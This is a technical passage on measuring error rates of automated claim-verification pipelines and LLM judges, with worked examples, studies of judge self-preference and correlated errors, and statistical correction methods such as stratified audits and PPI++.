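The denominator $s-f$, known as Youden's J, measures how well the pipeline separates wrong claims from correct ones. At zero, the pipeline flags both at the same rate and no correction is possible. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by this quantity, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks them identically. Choosing by plain accuracy can lead to a useless judge. If 3% of a model's claims are wrong, a judge that passes every claim is 97% accurate, but its $s-f$ is zero.

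A high $s$ isn't enough either. *AtomCite* (2026) compares its system for checking page citations in long documents with a simpler method that reads only the extracted text. The simpler method caught over 99% of errors but also flagged nearly half of the correct claims.

### Why accurate models have more artefacts among their flags

The artefact share follows from the same quantities:

$$\text{artefact share} = \frac{f(1-e)}{q}$$

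Here is the pipeline from the example applied to two models, each making 10,000 claims.

| | Model with 30% errors | Model with 3% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 2,550 of 3,000 | 255 of 300 |
| Correct claims flagged | 350 of 7,000 | 485 of 9,700 |
| Flag rate | 29% | 7.4% |
| Artefact share | 12% | 66% |

The pipeline handles both models' claims in the same way, but two thirds of its flags on the second model's claims are mistaken because that model has few errors to flag and many correct claims that can trigger a false flag. A developer who read those flags might wrongly suspect that the pipeline was biased against the model.

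The evaluator has to compare $s$ and $f$ directly, because the pipeline can treat two models differently even when their artefact shares are equal. If both models had a share of 12% and the pipeline still caught 85% of each one's errors, it would have to flag about 0.4% of the second model's correct claims, against 5% of the first's.

*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, includes a set of claims taken from the papers themselves. All of these claims are supported, so every flag is false. The researchers read 150 of these false flags, 30 from each of five verifiers, and attributed 55.3% to demands for overly specific evidence and 36.0% to evidence that the search missed. Claims known to be correct are a convenient way to measure $f$, although a sentence taken from a paper may be easier to match than a subject model's own wording.

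A fixed pipeline also shrinks the measured gap between models. The two models above differ by 27 points in accuracy but by 21.6 points in score (71.0% and 92.6%). When $s$ and $f$ are the same for both models, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $s-f$.

The bias changes direction as models improve. False flags and false passes balance when $f(1-e) = (1-s)e$, which here happens at an error rate of 25%. The pipeline slightly overstates the accuracy of models with error rates above 25% and understates the accuracy of models below it. A pipeline that looked unbiased on the models of 2023 can therefore understate the accuracy of current ones by several points, even if its code hasn't changed.

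### Twenty models with the same search results

The same arithmetic affects studies that divide failures between retrieval and the model. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked twenty models 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports and gave every model the same five retrieved extracts for each question. Of 20,682 failures, 48.9% came from retrieval, 44.7% were comprehension errors and 9.1% were hallucinations, with slight overlap between the categories.

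An earlier version of the study tested eleven models. Spörer reports that the share of model errors has risen since then because the larger set includes more models with weak comprehension. Adding these models increases comprehension failures without affecting the search. The explanation is arithmetically sound, but the update also reworded all six question types and tightened the grading instructions, and either change could have contributed to the rise.

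Comparing two models shows the effect more clearly. The extracts were insufficient for the same 575 questions for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 got about 88% of these wrong, or roughly 500. Its accuracy on the other 2,392 questions was 88.4%, which adds about 280 errors, so retrieval accounts for some 64% of its failures. GPT-4o's accuracy was 69.2% when the extracts were sufficient, or about 740 errors. If it also got about 88% of the 575 wrong, which is the average for all twenty models, retrieval accounts for only about 41% of its failures.

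These figures are for question answering, where the retrieved text goes to the subject model rather than to a verifier. In both settings, a percentage breakdown of failures depends on the models tested as much as on the pipeline. Failures per 1,000 questions, or per 1,000 claims, are easier to compare.

### A verifier that reversed the order of two models

So far, we have assumed that $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model. Min and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 by comparing FActScore's automatic estimates with human scores for the same biographies. The table shows results for three of their verifiers, with the difference from the human score in brackets.

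| Scored by | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA with retrieved passages | 56.6 (+14.1) | 75.4 (+17.1) | 71.6 (+0.1) |
| LLaMA with passages and a word-probability check | 41.1 (−1.4) | 58.7 (+0.4) | 61.6 (−9.9) |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6 (+5.1) | 65.1 (+6.8) | 72.3 (+0.8) |

The first LLaMA verifier scored ChatGPT above PerplexityAI, although human annotators had found PerplexityAI 13 points more accurate. If $s$ and $f$ were the same for every model, with $s$ larger than $f$, the more accurate model would always get the higher score. The verifier's error rates must therefore have differed between the two models, unless chance explains a 17-point error.

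The published scores also put a limit on $s$. The verifier flagged about 24.6% of ChatGPT's claims, while people found 41.7% unsupported. If every flag was right, the verifier caught 59% of ChatGPT's errors, and if some were wrong, it caught fewer. This limit is approximate because FActScore averages over biographies, not claims. For PerplexityAI, the verifier flagged almost exactly as many claims as people found unsupported, which could mean that its labels were accurate or that false flags and false passes cancelled out.

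The second LLaMA verifier passed a claim only if another model also gave the claim's words a high enough probability. This test nearly removed the error for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, but it made PerplexityAI's score almost ten points too low. No verifier was the most accurate for all three models. Min and colleagues suggest that the best choice of verifier depends on how closely a model's text resembles human writing.

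They later used two of their verifiers to score biographies written by twelve models and by people, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. This agreement supports the ranking, but both verifiers could share a bias towards a particular model, which only human labels for that model would reveal.

### What could make the rates differ

**Rare topics.** Searches fail most often on rare facts, which raises $f$ for a model that writes about obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which introduces prompts about rivers, natural disasters and cars, notes that a rare subject's own Wikipedia page usually holds too little for reliable checking. The paper therefore also collects every page that links to the subject's page. *Multi-FAct* (2024) compared FActScores based on other languages' Wikipedias with scores based on the English one, and found larger errors where the articles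 were shorter.

Two models given the same prompts can face this problem unequally, because one may decline more of them. In the FActScore test, ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If the refusals mostly concerned obscure people, ChatGPT's remaining biographies were easier to check. The difference can be much larger when models choose their own subjects. Saeed and Razniewski report that the three model families in LLMpedia had only 7.3% of their subjects in common.

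Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's measured precision on factual descriptions fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500, a smaller drop than for biographies. Longer answers may contain more errors, or more minor details that a search fails to confirm. Measured precision can't separate these two explanations, and there seems to be no published estimate of $f$ at different lengths.

Padding can also raise the scores of longer answers. Amatya and colleagues found that 36% of the biographies from one trained model, FactGRPO, contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points, depending on the training method, so a comparison that keeps them favours some methods.

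**Hedging.** *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o, as judges of answers that differed in wording but not in correctness. Most were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, so a cautious model could get more false flags. In an atomic-fact pipeline, however, the extractor often runs before the judge. LLMpedia instructs its extractor to skip hedged language, so a model that writes "probably" before its doubtful statements may keep them out of the score. Nobody seems to have measured the net effect on $s$ and $f$.

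**Copied text and search access.** A claim copied from Wikipedia should be easy to match to Wikipedia, which would lower $f$ for models that search and copy. PerplexityAI did both, and its different results in the FActScore test are consistent with this, but it also differed from the other models in other ways, so we can't tell from this one system whether copying was the cause. A search-based model could also be at a disadvantage if it found facts on pages that the pipeline's search doesn't reach.

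Evidence from LLMpedia suggests that resemblance to Wikipedia doesn't by itself determine how many claims Wikipedia supports. On 1,000 shared subjects, Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, was much closer to Wikipedia in wording than LLMpedia was (0.49 against 0.26 on a measure of shared vocabulary). Yet Wikipedia supported a smaller share of Grokipedia's sampled claims (79.1%) than of LLMpedia's (86.0%). Nobody established which claims were true, so the result doesn't show whether $f$ differed.

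**Related models.** A verifier may be more lenient towards a subject model from the same company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. They then used one model's answers to mark another's. The judge accepted wrong answers that it shared, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrated stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

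*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) extends this beyond company ties. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Studies disagree on whether LLM judges favour their own answers. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, judges rated their own models' answers 3.23% higher on average. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own model's medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested twenty judges on pairs of answers of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's and three were close to neutral. In *Benchmarking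 LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for avoiding hallucinations, while two other judges ranked it first.

Some of a judge model's apparent favouritism towards its own answers is also justified. The review *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a finding that strong judges prefer their own answers on verifiable tasks mostly because those answers are correct.

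Most of these experiments asked judges to rank whole answers or to mark them from memory. An evidence packet should leave less room for favouritism. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found little self-preference when a Llama judge was given the reference answer. The greater danger for a pipeline is probably that, when the packet doesn't settle a claim, the verifier will repeat an error it shares with the subject model. That would lower $s$ for related models. A direct test would give related and unrelated verifiers the same packets and compare their rates, but no such test seems to exist.

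### When mistakes cancel in the total

Wrong labels may not matter to an evaluator who needs only an overall score, as long as the errors cancel out. Saeed and Razniewski argue that this happens in LLMpedia. A human reviewer looked at the same evidence their judge, GPT-4.1-nano, had used to check 99 claims against Wikipedia.

| Verdict | Judge | Human reviewer | Judge's verdicts that the reviewer accepted |
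|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 33 | 37 | 87.9% |
| Refuted | 33 | 24 | 81.8% |
| Insufficient evidence | 33 | 38 | 93.9% |

The reviewer disagreed with about one verdict in eight, but the number of supported claims rose by only four. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the disagreements largely cancel out and that their headline figure, 68.4% of claims supported, is robust.

The sample can't show this, because the researchers chose equal numbers of each verdict. Disagreements over refuted claims account for many of the changed verdicts in the sample, but they would barely affect the full results, where only 1.2% of claims are refuted. If we apply the sample's acceptance rates to the full results, rejecting 12.1% of "supported" verdicts lowers the supported share from 68.4% to about 60%. Even if every rejected verdict from the other two groups became "supported", the share would rise to only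 about 62%.

That estimate is rough because it depends on only 33 supported verdicts. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. Accepting 81.8% of the refuted verdicts means accepting 27, but the reviewer's total for that class is 24.

All 99 claims came from GPT-5-mini, so the check does not show whether mistakes would cancel equally for the Llama and DeepSeek articles in the same study. Cancellation depends on the model's error rate. The pipeline with $s$ = 85% and $f$ = 5% gives the right total for a model with 25% errors, but reports more than twice the true number of errors for a model with 3%.

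### How many claims to review

In the review of REVEAL, 19 of the 40 unsupported steps (47.5%) were false, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 63%. The artefact share could therefore be anywhere from about 37% to 67%, even if the reviewers made no mistakes and the steps were a simple random sample.

Comparing two models takes far more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between artefact shares of 40% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 385 flagged claims from each model:

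$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.4(1-0.4)+0.5(1-0.5)\,]}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 385$$

Collecting 385 flags takes about 1,300 claims from a model with a 29% flag rate and about 5,200 from one with a 7.4% flag rate.

Small differences in $f$ matter most for accurate models and are the hardest to detect. Suppose the pipeline flags 7% of one model's correct claims, but the evaluator corrects that model's score using the 5% rate measured on another model. A true error rate of 3% then appears as 5.4%. Detecting the difference between 5% and 7% would take about 2,200 correct claims from each model.

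These calculations assume that claims are independent, but claims from the same answer aren't. If a search returns the page of a different Ines Halvorsen, the pipeline may wrongly flag several claims about the cellist. With $m$ reviewed claims per answer and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required sample grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. For five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, it rises from 385 to about 690.

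Reviewing one claim per answer avoids the problem, but a claim from a long answer is then less likely to be selected, so the evaluator has to give it more weight. The evaluator can instead keep all the claims and calculate the interval with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and records how much the result changes. The bootstrap should draw whole answers instead of single claims. When two models answered the same prompts, it should draw prompts and keep each pair of answers together.

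### Combining human and automatic labels

Human labels are accurate but expensive, while a pipeline can label thousands of claims cheaply. Several methods use both.

A *stratified audit* reviews random samples of flagged and passed claims separately and weights each result by the size of its group. If $p_F$ is the share of flagged claims that are wrong and $p_P$ the share of passed claims that are wrong, then

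$$e = q\,p_F + (1-q)\,p_P$$

For the model with 3% errors, the pipeline flagged 740 claims and passed 9,260. Reviewers read 200 from each group and find 69 errors among the flagged claims and one among the passed claims. The estimated error rate is 0.074 × 0.345 + 0.926 × 0.005, or about 3.0%. The same audit gives $s$, the estimated share of errors that the pipeline flagged, and $f$, the estimated share of correct claims that it flagged.

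Evaluators can divide claims further and concentrate on the difficult ones. *AtomCite*'s annotators reviewed all 608 cases in which a main verifier disagreed with the original label and another 306 in which only other methods did. They also checked 50 undisputed cases and found no wrong labels, but the 95% interval for the error rate still goes up to 7.3%. In a pipeline with 9,000 undisputed claims, that rate would mean about 650 errors, so undisputed claims need a larger sample than their apparent accuracy suggests.

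The *Rogan–Gladen method* applies the formula for $e$ with rates measured on a separate set of human-labelled claims. Lee and colleagues show that it still works if that set has a different proportion of errors from the new text, provided that $s$ and $f$ stay the same. Its disadvantage is the uncertainty in both rates, which the division by $s-f$ magnifies. With $n$ automatic labels, $m_w$ reviewed wrong claims and $m_c$ reviewed correct ones, the variance is approximately

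$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n}+\dfrac{e^2s(1-s)}{m_w}+\dfrac{(1-e)^2f(1-f)}{m_c}}{(s-f)^2}$$

For an accurate model, the last term in the numerator dominates, so the evaluator should use most of the human labels on correct claims. Under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule, the evaluator would label about seven correct claims for every wrong one in the 3% example.

*Prediction-powered inference* starts from a random sample that people have labelled and uses the pipeline to correct for chance differences between that sample and the full set. Suppose people find errors in 3.5% of 400 claims. The pipeline flagged 8.5% of those 400 but only 7.4% of all 10,000, so the sample probably has a slightly higher error rate than the full set. A version called PPI++ adjusts the human estimate by a fraction of that difference, choosing the fraction that minimises the variance. Here the fraction is about 0.34,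 which lowers the estimate from 3.5% to 3.1%. If the pipeline is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares such estimators and finds PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen.

The table compares the methods on the same invented pipeline, with 10,000 automatic labels and 400 human labels. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points, assuming the claims are independent.

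| Method | 3% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only, random sample | ±1.7 | ±4.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 wrong and 200 correct claims | ±3.7 | ±3.4 |
| PPI++, random sample | ±1.4 | ±2.7 |
| Stratified audit, 200 flagged and 200 passed claims | ±1.0 | ±2.7 |

For the accurate model, Rogan–Gladen is worse than ignoring the pipeline, and the seven-to-one allocation improves it only to about ±2.9. Lee and colleagues found a similar limit with real judges. On human preference votes from Chatbot Arena, none of the seven they tested was good enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone.

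The margin of ±1.0 for the stratified audit is too narrow, because it is based on only one error found among 200 passed claims. The true error rate in that group could be as high as 2.8%, which would raise the overall error rate to about 5%. When a pipeline passes most claims, an evaluator should shift some of the human checking from flagged claims to passed ones.

### One audit for several models

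Reusing one audit for every model saves labels, but it assumes that $s$ and $f$ are the same for each. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the consequences on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

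| Estimate | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw grades | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but it scored well below Qwen on the raw grades, and applying the same correction to both models nearly tripled the gap. The judge's $s-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to use. PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

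A statistically non-significant difference in $s-f$ between two models doesn't justify the common shortcut of correcting both with the same rates. The difference wasn't significant in the maths results, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead when the models were practically equal. A small audit can easily miss a difference in rates that is large enough to decide a close comparison.

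Fiedler's judges graded answers to exam questions, so the size of these errors may not carry over to atomic claims checked against evidence. The advice to publish $s$, $f$ and $s-f$ for each model with their intervals, and to state whether the models shared an audit, still applies. For a pipeline, the most useful design is a separate stratified audit of each model on the same prompts, with the same reviewers and instructions. If the resulting intervals are too wide to separate the models, the evaluator can report a tie or collect more labels, but a correction based on another model's audit won't show which model is better.
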